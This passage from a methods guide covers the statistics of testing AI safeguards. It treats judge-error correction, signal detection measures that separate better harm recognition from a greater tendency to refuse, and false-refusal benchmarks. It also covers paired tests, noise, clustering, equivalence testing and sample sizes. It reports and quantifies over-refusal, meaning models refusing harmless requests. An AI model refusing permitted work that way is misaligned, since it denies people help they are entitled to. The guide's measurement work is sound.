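For the model alone, the correction is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20. Without the correction, the measured fall is 51 instead of 60, which makes the safeguards look less effective than they are. If the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the denominator, here 0.85. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information.

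The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful answers that people labelled. With 100 human labels of each kind, the full stack's corrected rate would be 5% with a margin of about 5.8 points either way, which includes zero. Nearly all the uncertainty from the human labels comes from specificity, because most answers are safe and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Labelling 300 safe answers would cut the margin to about 4.3 points. At that stage, people could almost read all 400 answers, and for a test this small they probably should.

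With very few labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one catalogue from only three labelled items, and three of the study's four corrected rates were below zero.

### When the judge errs more in one arm

The correction above assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both arms, but a safeguard can easily change them. Suppose a safety prompt prevents none of the 80 harmful answers but adds a warning to each, and the warnings lower the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The judge now flags 48 harmful answers and 16 refusals, a total of 64, compared with 88 for the model alone, so the prompt seems to have prevented 24 harmful answers. Correcting both arms with the original 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises the apparent benefit to about 28, because dividing by J enlarges any difference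 between the arms, real or false.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, provide a real case. They tested office agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, using the same model in both arms. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the answers, and a person checked 855 pairs. Of the answers that the person considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 (4.5%) without memory and 112 of 678 (16.5%) with it. The totals and corrected figures below follow from the published counts:

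| Answers rated unsafe, of 855 | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | 11.0 points |
| By the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | 20.2 points |
| By the judge, after correcting both arms with its error rates without memory | 83 (9.7%) | 274 (32.0%) | 22.3 points |

Memory made the agents less safe, but the judge's scoring nearly doubled the measured effect, and a correction based on one arm would have increased it further. The judge's input revealed the arm because it included whatever the agent had retrieved from memory. In one case, the judge flagged an agent for revealing details about a patient, Thomas Davis, who appeared in the retrieved memory but not in the answer. In another, the agent wrongly confirmed a student's waiver in both arms, but the judge flagged only the answer written with memory.

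The judge's errors also depended on the material. In the tests with memory, it wrongly flagged 58 safe answers among 252 from a simulated university office, but only 2 among 186 from real emails of the energy company Enron. These errors are less likely to have distorted the main finding, that violations increase as memory grows, because the researchers found no type of error that depended on the amount of memory.

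Lee and colleagues show that one set of human labels can serve for several comparisons if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval well clear of zero. The same problem could also arise between two arms of one frozen model if the safeguard changes how answers are written.

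Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because the judge was almost useless on Gemma's biology answers. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the human labels in each arm and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

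The weight λ is close to zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Suppose people find 6% of a sample harmful, while the judge flags 16% of the same sample and 14% of the whole arm. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6% + (14% − 16%) = 4%. In Fiedler's biology test, the PPI++ estimate of Gemma's lead had the right direction but was too large, at 14.9 points.

Comparing the judge's error rates between arms can reveal a problem, but a shared correction can still mislead when the comparison finds no clear difference. In mathematics, where Gemma and Qwen were almost equal, Fiedler found no clear difference in how accurately the judges scored the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each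 model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ between models. Doing this in a safeguard study requires labelling a separate random sample from every arm.

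## Does the safeguard recognise harm better, or just refuse more?

Even with perfect scoring, a fall in harmful compliance does not show that a safeguard recognises harm. A system that refused every request would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero but would be useless. In the invented example, the full stack fulfilled 60 fewer harmful requests but refused 40 more harmless ones. The safeguards may have made the system better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only more likely to refuse anything that looks risky.

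An operator can usually make a system refuse more easily, by lowering a classifier's threshold or adding a stern sentence to the prompt. An expensive safeguard should make the system better at recognising harm.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes better recognition of harm from a greater tendency to refuse. Psychologists use it for memory tests, where someone who claims to remember every word gets all the old words right and all the new ones wrong. In a safety test, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is 1 minus the harmful-compliance rate, and the false-alarm rate FA is the false-refusal rate.

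The theory treats each request as giving the system some amount of evidence of harm, and the system refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence for harmless requests follows one bell curve, and the evidence for harmful requests follows another, further up the scale. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to models deciding when to act, gives the usual formulas:

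d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. If a system refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, d′ is 0. The system leans towards answering if c is positive and towards refusing if c is negative.

| Invented example | Model alone | Full stack |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
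| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.68 |
| c | 0.40 | −0.30 |

Discriminability rose slightly, while the criterion moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. A trade-off curve shows what this means for the number of errors. For a fixed d′, moving the threshold traces out the curve

H = Φ[z(FA) + d′]

where Φ is the reverse of z. If the model alone became strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, with no change in d′, its hit rate would be about 0.93 and it would fulfil about 29 harmful requests. So a stricter threshold could account for about 51 of the 60 requests that the full stack stopped, and better recognition for about nine.

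Even those nine are uncertain. If the two arms were separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the change in d′ would be about ±0.36, nearly twice the change itself. The margin on the change in c would be about ±0.18, far smaller than the fall of 0.70.

Some safeguards do improve recognition. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test of the Jev filter, d′ rose from 1.64 to 3.22 and c fell from 1.44 to −0.37, as calculated from the published counts. This is probably because the filter was a second model that judged harm separately, and the model it protected was very small and refused only about a quarter of harmful prompts on its own. A system prompt adds no second model, so it depends on what the main model can already recognise.

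### If the two curves have different widths

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a memory model with this assumption, using two normal distributions centred at d′/2 and −d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the widths differ, the calculated d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved.

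This could explain the whole rise in the invented example. If the evidence for harmful requests were about three-quarters as spread out as the evidence for harmless ones, both arms would lie on the same trade-off curve, and the system would have become stricter without recognising harm any better. If the evidence for harmful requests were more spread out than the evidence for harmless ones, the formulas would instead understate a real improvement.

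Shire and Kim's probes seem to be a real case of d′ changing while the ability to tell harmful from harmless inputs barely does. After the Mistral update, with the old threshold still in place, the probes' false-alarm and miss rates imply that d′ fell from 2.06 to 1.84. Their AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, barely changed. A plausible reason is that the scores for harmful and harmless inputs have distributions of unequal width.

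To check the assumption that the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, a tester needs hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds. If the assumption holds, plotting z(H) against z(FA) should give a straight line with a slope of 1. With a classifier's stored scores, the tester can calculate these rates at any number of thresholds and compare AUROCs without assuming any shape for the curves.

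A system prompt has no threshold to adjust, and temperature is a poor substitute. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that raising the temperature on factual questions changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* instead scores every question by the strength of the evidence. How steeply a model switches from "no" to "yes" as the score rises then measures its sensitivity, and the score at which it switches measures its criterion. A safety tester could do the same with requests graded from plainly harmless to plainly harmful.

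### System prompts on 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used signal detection theory to test system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following higher-ranking instructions, ignoring instructions inside quoted text, offering safe help, or treating supplied text as material to process. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts named the priority, explicit prompts also stated when it applied, and the third level added instructions for other or uncertain cases. They wrote three versions of each prompt, for a total of 72.

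Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 requests under every prompt. Of these, 600 were harmful, from XSTest and a standard set called HarmBench, and 250 were harmless, from XSTest. The study measured each effect by partial η², the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside:

| Partial η², all 13 models | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
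| Prompt clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |
| Which model answered | 0.914 | 0.942 |

The criterion, c, averaged 0.30 for the refusing prompts and 0.55 for the answering prompts, and it was lower for the refusing prompts in all 13 models. The largest difference in discriminability, d′, that the study reports between prompt families was from 2.25 for the evidence prompts to 2.46 for the answering prompts. A change in d′ is divided between the two error rates, so half of it is comparable with a change in c. By that measure, the choice of family moved the criterion about two and a half times as far as discriminability.

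Clearer prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′, which was 2.36 for the vague prompts and 2.41 for the clearest. A model with these average values would go from refusing about 75% of harmful requests to about 80%, and from refusing about 4.6% of harmless ones to about 5.8%.

Clarity may not be the cause, however, because the clearer prompts also had different content. One vague answering prompt contains only an instruction to respond helpfully and directly, while a version from the clearest level adds an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests. The extra refusals could come from that added instruction, and the study had no placebo prompts to separate the effect of clarity from that of content.

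The evidence on the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is limited. To save money, the researchers gave each model only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were harmful, so a single request could change a hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, is therefore very uncertain. The researchers also excluded empty answers that a provider's filter had blocked, which could make them undercount refusals. When they repeated the analysis on the 28 shared requests, prompts still affected c more than d′.

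The researchers left the arm without a system prompt out of these tests, so the tests only compare prompts with one another. They do not estimate the effect of adding a safety prompt to a bare model, which is the usual question in a frozen-model comparison. Also, d′ describes refusals, so a model that recognised a harmful request and fulfilled it anyway would score the same as one that failed to recognise the harm.

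Changing the model can change either d′ or c. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents abstain from tasks they should not do, counting each correct abstention as a hit. Between two generations of DeepSeek, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model differed mainly in being more willing to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c also rose.

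### Building a test of false refusal

To measure false alarms, testers need harmless requests that a crude safeguard would refuse. Ordinary requests, such as asking for a cake recipe, would trigger almost no false alarms, so testers write requests that use an alarming word innocently, such as asking how to kill a computer program, or that ask a legitimate question about a sensitive subject.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones, according to tairc's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*. The unsafe prompts resemble the safe ones, so a system that reacts only to alarming words will do badly on one group or the other. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts made to resemble harmful ones.

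A high d′ can come from cues in the test items, as with Fomin's probes. d′ also depends on how hard the items are, so values from different test sets are not comparable.

AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. This is less of a problem for detecting new false refusals, since a model that rarely refuses harmless prompts leaves plenty of room for an increase. It is a bigger problem for harmful prompts, because the safeguard can improve little if the model already refuses nearly all of them.

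FORTRESS, a test from the data company Scale, reports two scores out of 100, one for the risk in a model's answers to harmful requests and one for over-refusal. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* page gives results for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Average risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

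Each model in the table has a lower over-refusal rate but a higher risk score than the one above it, and the size of the trade-off varies widely. Over-refusal is 16.6 points lower for o1 than for Claude and risk is 7.6 points higher, while Gemini's over-refusal is only 3.8 points lower than o1's and its risk is 44.6 points higher. Ranking the models on risk alone would put Claude first without showing how much of its lead came from caution.

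### Combining both kinds of request in one score

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones. Its five evaluations are versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, plus a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas that call for judgement, such as bias and manipulation. Because the harms are severe, the index gives refusals more weight than compliance.

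The weighting stops a system from getting the top score by refusing everything, but it can still reward extra caution. Suppose a score gives two-thirds of the weight to refusals of harmful requests and one-third to answers to harmless ones. A system that refused everything would get 66.7. In the invented example, the model alone would get 85.0 and the full stack 91.7. Making the model strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests would raise its score to 90.1, which is about three-quarters of the full stack's improvement.

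For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where filters may be active, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. These setups match what a motivated attacker could use, but a gap between a proprietary and an open-weight model may come from filters as well as weights.

### The 2025 guardrail comparison

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared commercial filters, open classifiers and general-purpose models acting as moderators. They argue that no guardrail can reduce harm without making the system less useful, slower or more prone to false alarms. They all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested, and they built some of the test sets themselves. On one of these, made up of very long attack prompts, their product scored a perfect 1.000 and the next best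 guardrail scored 0.840.

The results are F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and wrong blocks. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and 0.010 on SAGE, a set of attacks, because it let almost everything through in both. It would have ranked first in a test with only harmless prompts, and a system that refuses everything would do well in a test with only harmful ones.

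One part of the study is close to a frozen-model comparison of the guard itself. The same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, moderated requests with a simple prompt, a detailed prompt that defined each category of harm, and a longer one that also required step-by-step reasoning. If PHTest contains only harmless prompts and SAGE only harmful ones, a score of F means that the guard got F/(2 − F) of them right. The rates below follow from that formula:

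| Gemini 2.0 Flash as the guard | SAGE attacks blocked | PHTest prompts blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 86% | 7% | 2.55 | 0.19 |
| Detailed prompt | 94% | 8% | 2.91 | −0.07 |
| Reasoning prompt | 97% | 30% | 2.35 | −0.66 |

The detailed prompt caught more attacks with few extra false alarms, which looks like better recognition. It also scored higher than the simple prompt on all five attack sets, while scores on the harmless sets changed by about a point at most. That is evidence against the strictest form of the "no free lunch" claim, although the detailed prompt took slightly longer on the attacks. The reasoning prompt would look best if judged only on blocked attacks, because it caught a few more SAGE attacks, but it also blocked nearly four times as many harmless prompts.

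### Answers that are neither refusal nor compliance

All these calculations count each answer as a refusal or a fulfilment, even if it is neither. For example, if a user asks how to get into a locked car, a model might respond with "Is it your car?" A clarifying question like this, or an offer of limited safe help, can be the best answer.

The conclusion can depend on how the tester counts answers that neither refuse nor fulfil a request, such as clarifying questions. Suppose that, in the invented example, 20 of the full stack's 380 refusals of harmful requests and 20 of its 60 refusals of harmless ones were really clarifying questions. If the tester counts every non-refusal as a fulfilment, the hit rate falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.15 to 0.10. The number of harmful requests counted as fulfilled doubles from 20 to 40, although nobody received any more harmful help.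 d′ drops from 2.68 to 2.56, and c goes from −0.30 to 0, so the full stack no longer appears to lean towards refusing.

In their signal detection analysis, Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only explicit refusals as hits. A prompt that led a model to offer safe help with a dangerous request instead of refusing would therefore have lowered the model's measured discriminability. They also sorted the answers into six types: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help, following higher-ranking instructions, and treating outside text as data.

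This finer count shows effects that the two-way score hides. The clarifying prompts raised the share of clarifying answers to 47.4%, from 32.3% under the other prompt families, and the safe-help prompts raised the share of safe help from 2.8% to 6.8%. These shares come from about 2.4 million answers, mostly to tests of conflicting instructions, so they do not measure responses to ordinary harmful requests.

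Finer categories are harder to score. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that saw only the answer. The researchers compared its final labels with one person's on 105 answers from the frontier models. The judge agreed on 18 of the 21 answers the person labelled as refusals and 14 of the 15 labelled as clarifications, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. It labelled the other 22 as compliance (15), refusal (6) or clarification (1).

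The person was not always right either. Seven of those 15 answers gave information without visibly declining or limiting anything, so they did not clearly meet the study's definition of safe help. In an answer that met it more clearly, the model declined to reproduce a long passage from a book and offered a summary.

Showing the judge the request as well as the answer would help, because the same paragraph about locks can be a full answer to one question and a safe alternative to another. The tester can then report clarification and safe help as separate outcomes, and calculate d′ and c twice, once counting these answers as refusals and once as fulfilments. A clarifying question is still hard to judge in a test that stops after one answer, because a model that asks about the car may go on to help no matter what the user replies.

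## How many test items are needed, and how certain is the result?

In the invented example, the full stack lowered harmful compliance by 15 points and raised false refusal by 10. A different set of 400 requests of each kind would have given slightly different figures, and a second run on the same requests might have too. Each figure therefore needs a margin of error, and the tester should work out before the test whether those margins will be small enough to be useful.

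### The same items in both arms

In a paired design, each request has a result in both arms, so the 400 harmful requests fall into four groups:

| Harmful requests, of 400 | Full stack refuses | Full stack fulfils | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone refuses | 314 | 6 | 320 |
| Model alone fulfils | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The evidence about the safeguards comes from the 72 requests whose result changed. The other 328 had the same result in both arms. With b = 66 requests that changed from fulfilled to refused, c = 6 that changed the other way, and n = 400:

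difference = (c − b) / n = −60/400 = −15 points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √63 / 400 = 1.98 points

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −18.9 to −11.1 points.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the same two counts:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 3,600/72 = 50

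If the safeguards made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When few items change, an exact version of the test calculates the probability by treating each change as a coin toss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact one-sided version to check whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. The test could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

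Of the 400 harmless requests, the model with safeguards refused 44 that the baseline had accepted and accepted 4 that the baseline had refused. The refusal rate therefore rose by 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 6.7 to 13.3 points and a McNemar statistic of 33.

A tester who had only the totals, or who had used different requests in each arm, would need the unpaired formula:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

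where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two arms. The interval for harmful requests would then run from −19.5 to −10.5, about 15% wider, and the one for harmless requests from 5.9 to 14.1, about 26% wider. Matching the paired precision on harmful requests would take about 527 requests in each arm.

Pairing helps because some requests are more likely than others to cause an error in both arms, and comparing each request with itself removes that shared variation. If the results in the two arms have correlation ρ, a paired test needs roughly (1 − ρ) times as many items as an unpaired one. The correlation in the invented example is only about 0.29 because the safeguards changed many results.

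Two language models' answers to the same test often agree more than that. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.

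The number of test items alone is a poor guide to precision. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods of helping a model answer questions about videos. One method changed the result on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from this method was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another method that changed more results.

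### Noise from the items and noise from the answers

The intervals above treat the 400 requests as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. Part of the uncertainty comes from which requests the tester happened to draw, and part from the variation in the model's answers between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and they add up:

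total variance = variance of the average result between items + average variance between answers to the same item

Running each request K times in each arm and averaging the results divides the answer noise by K but leaves the item noise as it was. For the difference between two arms,

standard error = √[(item variance + answer variance/K) / n]

Two runs of each arm are enough to roughly estimate its answer variance as half the share of items on which the runs disagree. Suppose two runs of the model alone disagree on 24 of the 400 harmful requests, and two runs of the full stack disagree on 16. The answer variance of the difference is then (0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.05. The total variance is 63/400, or about 0.158, so the remaining 0.108 or so is item variance.

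| Invented example, harmful requests | Answers needed in both arms | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, one answer each | 800 | ±3.9 points |
| 400 requests, five answers each | 4,000 | ±3.4 points |
| 400 requests, unlimited answers | – | ±3.2 points |
| 800 requests, one answer each | 1,600 | ±2.8 points |

Here, doubling the number of requests reduces uncertainty more than any number of repeated runs, because the safeguards affect only some requests. Repeated runs help most when the two arms behave almost alike on average and their answers vary unpredictably from run to run.

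That second situation is common when researchers compare models on ordinary tests. Wang studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 questions, so chance differences between models can be large:

| Analysis of HumanEval | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
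| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

In one comparison of two versions of a model during training, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from random variation in the model's answers. Averaging 36 answers per question would have cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

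All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the balance may differ for refusals. Larsen ran one small model under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's decision never changed on 68% of harmful prompts, so answer noise came only from the other 32%. A safety tester should measure the noise in a pilot rather than assume it follows the usual pattern.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The item variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong. The answer variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. On Wang's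 test of reasoning about code, temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 gave different mixtures of noise but about the same total. Changing the temperature can also change the average result, and then the test no longer describes the system that people use.

If the claim covers only the 400 requests in the test, item noise doesn't matter. The margin in the example then falls to ±2.2 points with one answer per request, and more runs can bring it as close to zero as the tester likes. That smaller margin doesn't apply to a claim about harmful requests in general. Wang makes a similar criticism of a published benchmark that takes its error bars only from repeated runs on the same questions.

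### Related items must stay together

The formulas for n items assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence. If the 400 harmful requests were really 80 requests in five wordings each, a safeguard that caught one wording would probably catch the others, and the test would contain much less information than its size suggests. Statisticians call each set of related items a cluster. The number of items needed grows by the design effect:

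design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of items in a cluster and r is the correlation between the changes within it. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 400 requests would then be worth about 133 separate ones, and the interval for harmful compliance would widen from −18.9 to −11.1 to about −21.7 to −8.3.

Real tests can have larger design effects. Miller found that on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On a mathematics test that translates each problem into several languages, the correct standard error was nearly twice the one calculated that way.

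Kotawala found an extreme case when comparing the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were treated as independent, 432 would have been enough to tell the fourth and fifth models apart reliably. But the difference between these two models was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. Estimates based on only 14 subjects are rough, and the figures varied when Kotawala grouped the questions in other ways.

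Conversations have the same problem, because a model's earlier replies influence what follows. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with and without a safety layer made by Sword Health, the researchers' employer. The tests produced 662 conversations, with 9,348 turns in total, based on 200 invented patient profiles. Treating those turns as 9,348 separate pieces of evidence would make the result look far too certain. The main analysis used a statistical model that allows for several ratings of the same conversation.

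A simple way to keep related items together is the cluster bootstrap. In the version with 80 requests, the tester would:

1. draw 80 requests at random from the list, allowing the same one to come up more than once;
2. include all five wordings of each drawn request, with the results from both arms;
3. calculate the difference between the arms;
4. repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

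Kaplan used this method in the October study, which had 30 questions about seeking resources, each worded six ways. Kaplan resampled the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings. Repeated answers to one request also belong together, so the tester can average them before calculating the standard error or keep them in the same cluster.

### No significant difference is not no difference

Suppose the tester replaces the output filter in the full stack with a cheaper one. Of the 400 harmless requests, 12 that were accepted are now refused and 8 that were refused are now accepted, so the refusal rate rises by one percentage point. McNemar's statistic is 16/20 = 0.8, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The cheaper filter may still refuse more harmless requests than the old one, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.2 to +3.2 points.

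In equivalence testing, the tester must show that nothing important changed. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out changes larger than the margin, one for a rise and one for a fall. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. For the cheaper filter, that interval runs from −0.8 to +2.8 points, so the data show equivalence within a margin of 3 points but not 2.

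Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero:

n = 6.18 × d / margin²

where d is the share of items whose result changes between arms. The cheaper filter changed 5% of results, so a 2-point margin would need about 773 requests. Singh studied compressed models, whose makers often claim that they are almost as good as the originals. In the typical comparison, 12% of results changed, which would require 1,855 items for a 2-point margin. Halving the margin multiplies the requirement by four.

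Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Equal totals can also mislead. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. An equivalence test on the totals would not detect such changes, so testers should also report how many items changed in each direction.

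When only a change for the worse matters, the tester needs only one of the two tests. *SafeStart* (2026) describes a way to protect a model's safety when it runs with fewer of its internal components to save computation. Under its test plan, the method passed if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in harmful answers was below 3 points.

The margin can decide the result, so it should be based on the practical decision. Gringras considered the 2-point margin in the scaffold study the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. ReAct's effect was statistically significant and fell inside that margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) also reports statistically significant differences inside the margin for four models that solved puzzles in English and Korean, with gaps of up to 4.8 points and a 10-point margin. A 10-point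 margin would be far too generous for most safeguard tests. In the invented example, it would allow up to 40 more refusals among 400 harmless requests.

### Zero failures in 400

Even if a stronger stack fulfilled none of the 400 harmful requests, its true failure rate could be above zero. A system that fulfils 0.5% of such requests would still have a 13% chance of fulfilling none of the 400. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for this result, which understates the uncertainty.

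The upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which zero failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

If none of n independent test items fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This approximates the bound from a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which can be calculated for any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of interval to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt.

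An upper limit of 0.75% would mean up to 7,500 harmful answers per million harmful requests. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an even rarer failure, an unsafe answer that a model produces once in a million tries. Trying each prompt ten times would almost certainly miss it.

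The 0.75% limit also depends on the requests being separate and similar to those the system will face. Testing 40 requests ten times each would not support it, and testing 400 ordinary requests would not either if the threat is an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works.

### Testing many outcomes

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect about one time in 20 when there is none. If a tester checks 20 unrelated outcomes and the safeguards affect none of them, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Safeguard studies easily reach 20 comparisons by testing several arms on several kinds of harm.

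The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real effects. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. With five tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4 and so on, and the tester stops at the first one that fails. Suppose the p-values for five kinds of harm are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.6. Without a correction, the first four would count as findings. With Holm's method, only the first two do, because 0.03 is above 0.05/3.

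Kotawala calculated that the Bonferroni correction would require 2.11 times as many questions for 40 leaderboard comparisons. Even without the correction, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size shown. With the correction, the number rose to 14.

To keep the correction small, the tester can name one or two main outcomes before the test and correct only for those. In the invented example, these are harmful compliance and false refusal, and both effects are large enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction. The tester can still explore other outcomes, but should label them as exploratory and check anything interesting on new items. The tester should also check a possible new danger this way, even if it is not significant after correction.

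Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they become significant also amounts to running many tests. Some statistical methods allow continuous checking, but they need more data. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's version needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test with a fixed sample size.

### Choosing the number of items

The sample size should follow from the smallest effect that would change a decision. An operator might reject the safeguards if they raised false refusals by 5 points, for instance, but tolerate a smaller rise. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ at the 5% level, a paired test needs about

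n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

items, where d is again the share of items whose result changes. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

| Smallest effect that matters | 6% of results change | 12% change | 18% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 180 items | 370 | 560 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,040 | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 1,170 | 2,350 | 3,520 |

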